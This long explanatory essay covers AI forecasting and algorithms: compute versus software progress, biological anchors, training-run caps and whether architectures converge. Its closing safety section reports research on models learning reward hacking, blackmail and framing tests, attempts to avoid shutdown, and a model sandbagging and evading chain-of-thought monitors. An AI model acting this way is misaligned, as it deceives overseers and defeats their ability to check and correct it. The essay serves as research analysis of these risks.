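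So a 352-fold handicap might have caused a delay of far more than 4.2 years. If budgets hadn't grown at all until LSTMs caught up, the delay would have been 22 years. That is almost certainly too long, because neural networks were already valuable for recognising images and speech, and investors often pay for compute years before it brings in any revenue. The forecasters also note that revenue depends on other things, such as profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

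A learning algorithm that produces more useful systems also attracts investment, which pays for more compute and brings the date further forward. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

Few forecasts include this feedback, but *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, does. If AI automates some tasks faster than investors in the model expected, they revise their beliefs about the pace of automation and change how much they invest. The model also limits the growth of compute through constraints on supply chains and on how much heat computers can give off.

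### How forecasters treat algorithms

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the best-known forecast that starts from a compute requirement. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) by comparing it with the human brain and other biological processes. She assumed that better algorithms would steadily lower the requirement while the available compute grew. Her median date was about 2050.

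In a simple version of this approach, the requirement is R times what today's largest runs can supply, compute grows g times a year, and better software reduces the requirement s times a year. The wait is then

T = ln R / (ln g + ln s)

Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of about 10 for s, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table uses that range and an invented R of one million.

| Yearly software improvement | Wait if compute grows 4.1× a year | Wait if compute stops growing |
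|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years | 19.9 years |
| 10× | 3.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 50× | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |

A 25-fold difference in the assumed rate of software progress moves the date by only four years if compute grows quickly, but by 16 years if compute stops growing. This helps explain why Cotra's date was sensitive to her assumption about software. Epoch AI says her date may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress.

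The formula treats g and s as independent, but if most gains depend on scale, s falls when compute stops growing, and most of the waits in the right-hand column are too short. Gundlach and colleagues make this criticism of recent forecasts, including *GATE* and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, which assume that efficiency improves smoothly whatever the amount of compute.

Later models, including *GATE* and one by Tom Davidson, treat software progress as the result of research instead of assuming a rate. In both, AI gradually takes over more of the research, and the compute requirement still comes from comparisons with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had expected. *GATE* gives 2034 with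 its median settings.

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on trends in what AI can do instead of on the brain. Its model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute", and estimates how much effective compute AI will need by extrapolating time horizons (the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans). In most of its simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence). The first milestone, the Automated Coder, is a much lower bar than advanced AI. It is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

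In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and neither had changed his mind about algorithms.

The August update added a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. But estimates of the current uplift vary widely. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in a survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because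 of who agreed to take part. The wait would be 13 months if uplift is now 4 and 33 months if it is 1.2.

This method extrapolates the combined effect of compute, data and algorithms, so it doesn't address which algorithm matters. The extrapolation is sensible as long as all three keep improving as they have. The group's full model allows for slower growth in compute, and since August it has included the time needed to retrain a model before new algorithms help. It still assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make his forecast a bit later.

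### Can the brain tell us how much compute is enough?

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised Cotra's whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the brain's compute is very weak evidence of how much AI will need, because the two use different algorithms. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to predict when advanced AI will arrive. In his view, the compute required depends on how well people understand intelligence, so a discovery could suddenly lower it by an amount that nobody could predict from a smooth curve.

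Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, replied that he found the report more useful for setting rough bounds on the date than for pinpointing it. If even an inefficient method would work with a certain amount of compute, advanced AI should arrive by the time people have that much, and discovering a better method could only make it arrive earlier. This is a good answer if known methods are sufficient, but there is no such upper bound if they would plateau.

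Another reply is that forecasts based on the brain have done fairly well. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes their track record as "surprisingly good" compared with what most people at the time would have said. Around the year 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the brain's operations per second to predict AGI in the late 2020s. But in 1988 Hans Moravec used the same method to predict 2010, and in 1999 changed this to 2040. Since his two dates were 30 years apart, the method may identify the right half-century, but it is too imprecise to estimate how many years a different algorithm would move the date.

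Byrnes had already made a narrower objection to one part of the report, the "lifetime anchor". Cotra estimated that a brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 30 years of experience comes to about 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by about 1,000 because she expected artificial learning to be less efficient than the brain. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because 10^24 FLOP would have cost only about $10 million in 2019. Many companies could have afforded a run of that size or many times larger, but nobody had produced transformative AI.

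Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, answered that nobody can run an algorithm that hasn't been invented. He also thought the factor of 1,000 adjusted the estimate in the wrong direction. For example, 30 neurons might together produce a regular wave of activity. Simulating each neuron takes a lot of computation, but a programmer who knows what the circuit does can replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. A brain-like algorithm might therefore need less than 10^24 FLOP once people had optimised it.

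If advanced AI depends on discovering a new algorithm rather than on getting more compute, the formula ln f / ln g doesn't apply. The date of advanced AI would be the date of the discovery plus the time needed to develop it. Byrnes based his estimate of that time on deep learning, which took seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed three to six years for a new method, since researchers could reuse much of the existing hardware, funding and expertise. Even allowing for slow training runs, he thought it plausible (a chance of more than 25%) that the whole process would take under ten years and that training the final system would cost less than $10 million.

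Some readers thought Byrnes was too cautious about the engineering. One wrote that he and two colleagues had taken less than a year to turn a rough paper on a new learning algorithm into fast, scalable software. Another argued that many copies of a system could learn in parallel, so gaining 30 years of experience would not take 30 years. A third asked why anyone should believe people can understand the brain's algorithm, or that they will find it before something else works. Byrnes replied that he was only arguing about what would follow if they did.

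Compute has become much cheaper since then. The whole Olmo 3 project, including about 10^24 FLOP of initial training, cost $2.75 million. The largest training runs now use around 10^26 FLOP. If today's systems fall short of advanced AI and Cotra's estimate for the brain is roughly right, current algorithms need at least 100 times more compute than the brain does. That is consistent with both Byrnes's view and Cotra's original factor of 1,000.

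### Limiting compute or limiting research

These calculations also matter for proposals to slow AI down by capping the size of training runs. A fixed cap gets weaker over time because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes how this lets more people afford a given level of performance and lets those with the most compute reach new levels first.

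Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. According to the proposal, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap would match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs after about four years. The proposal therefore also includes restrictions on algorithm research, even though it describes them as normally a bad idea. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, such a cap would stay effective for longer than people have assumed.

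But the threefold figure comes from years in which compute was growing quickly. Forethought compares the gains from 2017 to 2025 at the compute people really used with the gains if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP:

| | Compute grew as it did | Compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency | 21,400-fold | 155-fold |
| Time for the requirement to halve | About 7 months | About 13 months |

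If the requirement halves every 13 months, the cap would last about seven years instead of four. These numbers rely on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, and some of the paper's estimates have since been lowered. The rate at 10^24 FLOP could also be different. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, which everyone already has, so without another discovery of that size, a cap could last much longer.

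Small developers would also catch up more slowly than the usual estimates imply. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 10^16 FLOP, about a decade of algorithmic progress could amount to only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give over ten years.

Better data could more easily undermine a cap on the size of training runs. Some methods of selecting text help small runs more than large ones, so a cap wouldn't make them less useful. A cap also doesn't limit the number of runs. A company with 10^26 FLOP of compute could try a hundred ideas at the maximum size of 10^24 FLOP, and might find good methods for that size faster than it would have without the cap.

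The proposed cap happens to equal Cotra's estimate of the compute in a human lifetime. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm would need no more than that, the cap wouldn't stop anyone who had discovered one from using it.

*AI 2040*, a plan that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes the opposite policy. It would let training runs grow from about 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because scale-dependent improvements get easier to notice as compute grows. If an improvement's advantage grew with compute as the transformer's seems to, a millionfold increase in compute would multiply that advantage by nearly 50. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two today would then cut it by a factor of about 95, which would be hard to miss.

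Forethought calls scale-dependence only moderate evidence that such restrictions would fail, and past improvements may not be a good guide to future ones. Restrictions could still slow the search for improvements like method P, whose advantage doesn't grow with compute. But a fourfold gain of that kind equals only about a year of compute growth.

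## Do different algorithms trained on the same data produce similar systems?

The choice of algorithm could also affect what kind of AI arrives. If every capable method produced much the same system from the same data, the algorithm would affect only when AI arrives and how much it costs. Betker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, came close to claiming this. After training many generative models at OpenAI, he wrote that, with enough parameters and training time, nearly every model trained on the same dataset ends up at the same point. He reported that large convolutional image generators make the same pictures as transformers, and that generating a picture piece by piece gives the same results as diffusion, which starts from noise and gradually removes it. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that the other choices only affect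 how efficiently compute turns into an approximation of that dataset.

The post is a short personal observation with no measurements, so it's better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence. But there is a mathematical reason to take it seriously. A language model's average loss has two parts:

loss = E + KL(p‖q)

E is the irreducible loss, p is the true probability distribution over the next token, and q is the model's. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. So if an LSTM and a transformer both reached the irreducible loss, they would give the same probabilities for every next token, even if they worked differently inside.

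Real models don't reach that limit, and two models with the same remaining loss can make different errors. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, for example, a convolutional network matched a transformer's loss but scored about ten points lower on tests of language understanding. The loss is also an average over the kind of text in the training data, so it doesn't constrain what a model does with inputs that never occur there.

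### When the data fit several rules

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick one rule over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose two learners are trained on three examples, in which 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4, and 3 with 6. One learner fits a straight line, while the other copies the answer from the closest example.

| Input | Answer in the training data | Straight-line learner | Closest-example learner |
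|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | None | 20 | 6 |

Both learners fit the training data perfectly, so you can't distinguish them by their training loss. Adding examples brings the learners into agreement only in the range the examples cover. If you add every whole number up to 100, they agree about 10 but still disagree about 1,000.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about addition in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. People want a network to learn a procedure for adding that works for any numbers, but the network can also fit its examples with shortcuts that work only in a limited range. They think more data won't fundamentally solve this problem. That may be too pessimistic for tasks where the examples cover nearly everything people will ask, but it's a fair warning for other tasks.

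Betker's claim can't be true of every learning method. An n-gram model is an extreme counterexample, because sentences about cats don't help it predict sentences about ferrets. The claim is more interesting when limited to neural networks trained by gradient descent, which may share enough of their inductive bias to end up similar.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

The easiest way to compare two systems is to ask them the same questions. Researchers look at the questions both systems get wrong and count how often they choose the same wrong answer. Counting agreement on all the questions would be misleading, because two models that each get 90% right, with unrelated mistakes, are both right on 81% of the questions and so agree on at least that many.

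Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with the multiple-choice results on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues then estimated which characteristics are associated with shared mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the agreement rate was 7.6 percentage points higher for models with the same architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same developer. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 5 points higher on that leaderboard and 13.5 points higher on HELM. They report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which used a different measure, also found that more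 capable models make more similar mistakes.

So architecture has a modest effect on mistakes. The effect of architecture alone may be even smaller than 7.6 points, because developers often build a new model by training an existing open one further, and the two then share parameters and training data as well as an architecture.

Random guessing is also too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. People who hadn't studied law might well choose the same options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a better baseline, which is how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide.

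Faulty questions are harder to correct for. If the official answer is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and better models will agree more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists faulty questions, shared misconceptions and biases from pretraining as possible explanations for confident errors that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models had in common. It compared the models on only 46 questions, too few to separate these explanations.

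The similarity has practical effects whatever its cause. In the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model because most of the models are weaker, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. Some of that difference is desirable, since all the firms were hiring for the same job and some applicants suited it badly.

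None of these studies held the training data fixed. The models came from companies that train on overlapping but different collections of text, so the results show that today's models are similar, but not how much of the similarity comes from the data.

### Comparing the insides of networks

Two systems could give the same answers for different reasons, so researchers also compare representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each input. They can't compare these lists number by number, because two networks can store the same information in different arrangements. In model stitching, they connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned conversion, then test whether the combination still works. Another method compares neighbours. For a given photo, researchers find the ten other photos that each network represents most similarly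 to it, then count how many appear in both sets. If three do, the score is 0.3.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used the neighbour method on 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and datasets. The models that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from each other more. The hypothesis in the title is that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even if some of them learn from pictures and others from text. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons:

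- Few representations work for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
- A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, whatever its architecture.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and the preference may get stronger with size.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" concludes that scale is sufficient for models to converge but that some methods use it more efficiently than others, which is close to the sufficiency claim. The paper also notes that the convergence may be partly social, because researchers tend to want AI that resembles human thinking and they all build what runs well on the same chips.

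### How much of the similarity survives scrutiny?

The evidence for a single shared model of reality has weakened since then. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some measures of similarity give even unrelated representations a positive score when each representation is a long list of numbers and there are few test items. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

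Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs so that captions no longer matched their pictures, recalculating the scores many times, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. On one measure of overall structure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Better models seem to be more similar in which things they represent as alike, but not in how far apart they place them.

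Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then tested the neighbour result on 15 million pairs of pictures and captions, whereas Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024. In the smaller set, the nearest match to a photo of a car may be the only other car, so a vision model and a language model both pick it. With 15 million pairs, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

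This is evidence against the idea that pictures and text lead to the same representation, but much weaker evidence against Betker's claim. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, though some pairs were closely related, such as two sizes of the same language model. In another test, six language models from different families ranked the similarities between items of the same category in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

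*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it notes that different measures give inconsistent results. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represent their inputs similarly but differ in the later processing that leads to an answer. The models' similarity score was higher before training (0.864) than after it (0.612). Similarity before training can't come from the data. Some of it must come from the shared architecture, and some may come from the statistical problem that Gröger and colleagues describe.

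### Two architectures, one dataset

The cleanest test of Betker's claim is to change the architecture while keeping the data the same. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia, a transformer with 160 million parameters, with Mamba, a state-space model with 130 million. Both were trained on the Pile and used the same tokenizer.

Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal numbers into separate features. A feature might respond to a punctuation mark or a particular kind of phrase. They ran Pythia and Mamba on a million tokens of text, then matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it.

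| What Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, with the autoencoders trained again | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture reduced the match only slightly more than changing the random start did. The matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature halfway through Pythia was usually about halfway through Mamba. The comparison may slightly overstate the similarity, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate features to match.

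A bigger limitation is that the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a digit or a prefix. Complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The same was true of the two Pythias, so the architecture isn't the only cause, but the evidence for convergence is still weakest for the features that probably matter most to reasoning. Both models are also tiny by current standards. A later comparison, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), similarly concluded that the two architectures move information differently but share a set of features that depends on the statistics of the training data.

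Wang and colleagues also examined how each network repeats a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Professor Okafor" appears once and "Professor" appears again, a good guess for the next word is "Okafor". In a transformer, one attention component records which word came before each word, and another finds the word that followed "Professor" last time. Mamba, which has no attention, combines neighbouring words, stores the combination in its memory, and retrieves it when "Professor" appears again. The procedure is nearly the same, except that Mamba stores the information one token late, which nobody has explained.

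Models that use similar procedures may still differ in ability, especially since Mamba's memory has a fixed size. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) tested the architectures on artificial tasks that require retrieving information from context, and found substantive differences in how they do this and where they fail. As with Tay and colleagues' networks, the average loss may not reveal such differences.

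### What the optimiser changes

Architecture limits which functions a network can represent, but training may never reach some of them. Pascanu and colleagues give recurrent networks as an example. In theory, a recurrent network can carry out any computation, including tracking something that changes over thousands of steps. But the training signal can fade to almost nothing on its way back through those steps, so gradient descent never finds the right parameters. The function a network learns therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the architecture and the data.

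Many different parameter settings can fit the training data well, and Pascanu and colleagues argue that different optimisers lead to different settings. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, then on the same images with the pixels rearranged, then on a third arrangement. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, starting each from the same parameters. The network trained with Shampoo best retained its performance on the earlier tasks, and its representations took up fewer dimensions.

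They think this is because AdamW and SGD treat each parameter separately. If changing either of two parameters would fix an error, these optimisers change both, overshoot, and have to correct for it later. Shampoo partly accounts for how a change in one parameter affects the others, so it may disturb less of what the network has already learned. In a second test, a network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair it was trained on, and smaller training steps didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs.

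An optimiser can also produce a chosen trait deliberately. Suppose each parameter θ changes by

−α · |θ|^β · gradient

where α is the step size. With β = 1, a parameter of 0.01 moves only a hundredth as far as a parameter of 1 when their gradients are equal. Small parameters tend to stay small, and developers can then delete many of them with little effect on accuracy. Training gets slower and harder to tune, so anyone who judged this optimiser only by speed would reject it.

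Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as more like thought experiments than proof, which seems right for networks this small. They also concede that changing how the model's parameters are defined can produce the same effects as changing the optimiser. This doesn't support Betker's view, since neither change alters the data.

There is also some evidence from language models. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares models pretrained with Muon or AdamW and then fine-tuned. The two optimisers lead to different trade-offs between learning new material and forgetting old material. Muon does better at first, but AdamW does better after enough pretraining data. If all models converged with enough training, the gap should shrink towards zero, but here it reversed.

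Results from toy tasks may not carry over so well. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) suggests that a transformer trained with Muon on one such task stores closely related information in separate parts of its attention, so it doesn't learn what the pieces have in common. But when the researchers switched the loss to cross-entropy, which is usual for language models, neither Muon nor SGD seemed to find the common structure.

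### Which traits come from the data?

For networks trained by gradient descent on the same text, the data probably determine most of what a model knows, which things it treats as similar, and many of its misconceptions. Betker's observation about image generators fits this, because people mostly ask for the kinds of pictures the generators were trained on. The data seem to have less influence on how reliably a model retrieves a detail from a long text, how much it forgets when trained further, and what it does in situations unlike its training. The evidence about unfamiliar situations is mostly theoretical, so a useful experiment would be to train several architectures on identical data at a large scale and compare how they fail.

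Convergence is also weak evidence about the new methods that critics of language models propose, because most of these methods would change the data as well as the algorithm. LeCun's world models learn from cameras, and Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that such a system would share broad categories with a language model but organise the details differently. The agents Sutton and Javed want to build would collect their own experience, so two of them could start with the same algorithm and end up with different data.

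## Which algorithmic choices change how safe a system is?

Two AI systems with much the same knowledge can differ in whether they cheat, whether people can follow their reasoning, and whether they stay the same after release. Developers influence all three through the learning algorithm, and some of their choices hardly affect when advanced AI arrives.

### Imitating text or earning rewards

Pretraining and reinforcement learning reward different things. In simplified form, their objectives are:

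pretraining: maximise the sum of log q(token a person wrote | text before it)

reinforcement learning: maximise the average of R(answer the model wrote)

Here q is the probability that the model gives to the token, and R is the reward. The second formula depends on the score but not on whether the model did the task, so a model that scores well without doing the task gets full credit. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, if a program marks code by running tests and counts anything that doesn't fail as a pass, a model can get full marks by writing code that quits before the first test.

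Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Seven honest attempts fail and score 0, and in the eighth the model cheats by quitting early and scores 1. GRPO, a common training method, compares each score with the group's average, which is 0.125. The cheating attempt is 0.875 above the average and the honest ones are 0.125 below it, so training makes cheating more likely. Once the model cheats in all eight attempts, every score equals the average and the model stops changing.

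### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

Cheating on a coding test does little harm by itself, but learning to cheat may change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail. The model could still pass by quitting early or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs, and its instructions hinted at both tricks. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

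Jose and Stastny then averaged ten scores for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. Eight came from conversations in which another AI model looked for behaviour such as deceiving the user or helping with clearly harmful requests. The ninth came from a test in which the tested model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. The tenth came from a test in which it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to give AI a bigger role.

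Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, and the five runs ended with average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. It didn't rise in models trained on a version of the tasks repaired so that the tricks didn't work. It also didn't rise in models told during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. Those models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to.

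Jose and Stastny's explanation is that pretraining text links cheating with other bad behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat also starts to behave badly in other ways. Telling the model that it may cheat seems to break that link. If they are right, the reward causes the cheating, but the spread to other bad behaviour depends on the data.

Other experiments found much less spread. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, on a wider variety of coding tasks without telling them that tricks existed. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS even replaced a program the tests relied on with one that always reported success. But both models scored about zero on six tests of wider misalignment, except that Kimi sometimes failed the test about the monitoring system, as it had before training.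 Adding instructions that called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable" didn't cause wider misalignment either, although the models kept cheating.

They suggest that varied tasks teach a model separate tricks, while a few tricks that always work might teach it that it is a cheat. They admit that they thought of this after seeing the results, and that their training may have been too weak. Another suggestion is that earlier studies caused the spread by first training models on documents about reward hacking. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny's main runs used no such documents, although the instructions did mention the tricks.

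*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports results in between. The models, at the UK AI Security Institute, cheated consistently, but only some models and runs showed wider misalignment. In reply to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to tell whether permission to cheat helps. So reward hacking sometimes spreads to other behaviour, but nobody can yet predict when.

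Imitation isn't safe by itself either. In *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), some models trained only to imitate harmless cheating later encouraged users to poison their husbands or tried to avoid being shut down. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that a model learned to cheat when as little as 1% of its examples contained cheating, and that later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. Yudelson and Ivanov couldn't make two of their models broadly misaligned through rewards, but both became broadly misaligned when they imitated insecure code.

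### How much of a model's ability comes from imitation?

Byrnes still thinks today's language models seem fairly benign mainly because they imitate human text. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that people who act kindly in ordinary text usually aren't planning a betrayal, so a model that imitates the text mostly picks up lasting kindness. Training on human ratings then selects answers that look kind, whether or not that kindness would last when an opportunity for betrayal came up. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks selects whatever succeeds, which he expects to increase lying and cheating.

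He illustrates the balance with made-up chances of a model producing a difficult mathematical proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10^-50 |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% |

On a logarithmic scale, pretraining supplies 47 of the 49.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or 95%. Byrnes concludes that the later stages mostly choose among behaviours the model has already learned. But this conclusion depends heavily on the choice of scale. A customer would say that the later stages' improvement, from 0.1% to 30%, made the model useful. Byrnes also expects the argument to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, and says people should then worry more about deception.

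Some evidence goes against a simple trade-off between capability and safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is both more capable and better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI credits improvements ranging from how it chooses pretraining data to how it grades answers in reinforcement learning. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the results suggest that developers can reduce misbehaviour by rewarding the right things.

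### Reasoning that people can read

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Overseers can read these steps or have another AI model check them for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere call this a new but fragile opportunity for safety.

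The opportunity comes from the transformer's architecture. While a transformer computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To send a result back to the earlier layers, the model has to output it as a token and then take that token as input. Suppose a network has 60 layers and can do one step of a calculation in each. A problem with 200 steps, each dependent on the one before, takes at least four passes, so the model has to output intermediate results at least three times.

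This doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, but they usually can, because it learned to write from human text. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often write things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Written reasoning also helps after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened.

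Monitoring misses reasoning that is short enough to stay inside the network. Training can also make the written reasoning less useful. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text without behaving any better. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking, as models change, whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it includes what the reader needs to know.

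In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into words. These numbers can carry much more information than words. One token from a vocabulary of 30,000 holds at most 15 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds about 65,000, though a network wouldn't use all of that capacity. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments with such models from 2024 and 2025 and warn that the models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

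OpenAI has since used a limited form of latent reasoning in Astra, known as a looped transformer or recurrent depth (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*). The model passes its internal numbers through the same group of layers several times before producing a token. In the example above, looping the whole network four times would cover all 200 steps with nothing written down. Kahn reports that in some studies, looped transformers performed as well as ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less compute.

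Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied to critics that the company cares deeply about monitoring. He and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable. He also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

OpenAI's tests show that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

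OpenAI doesn't say that looping caused the decline, and Astra differs from its predecessor in many other ways. Testing whether it did would require training and comparing two models that differ only in looping. The result also makes the improvement in alignment harder to interpret. If the system that flagged misbehaviour in the coding tasks reads chains of thought, flags could have fallen partly because the model reveals less.

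### Learning after release

Developers now release the same parameters they tested. A continual learner of the kind Sutton and Javed want to build would keep changing after release, so tests done before release would apply only to the version tested.

If an AI keeps learning after it is tested, its abilities could change. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that an AI might not understand something during testing and then work it out later. If it failed a test of dangerous skills in January, that would be weak evidence about what it could do in June. Its aims could also change as it thought of options that hadn't occurred to it before. And it might lose some of its safety training as it learned new things, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

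There would also be more systems to test. If 1,000 companies each used a copy for six months, the developer would have 1,000 different systems instead of the one it has today.

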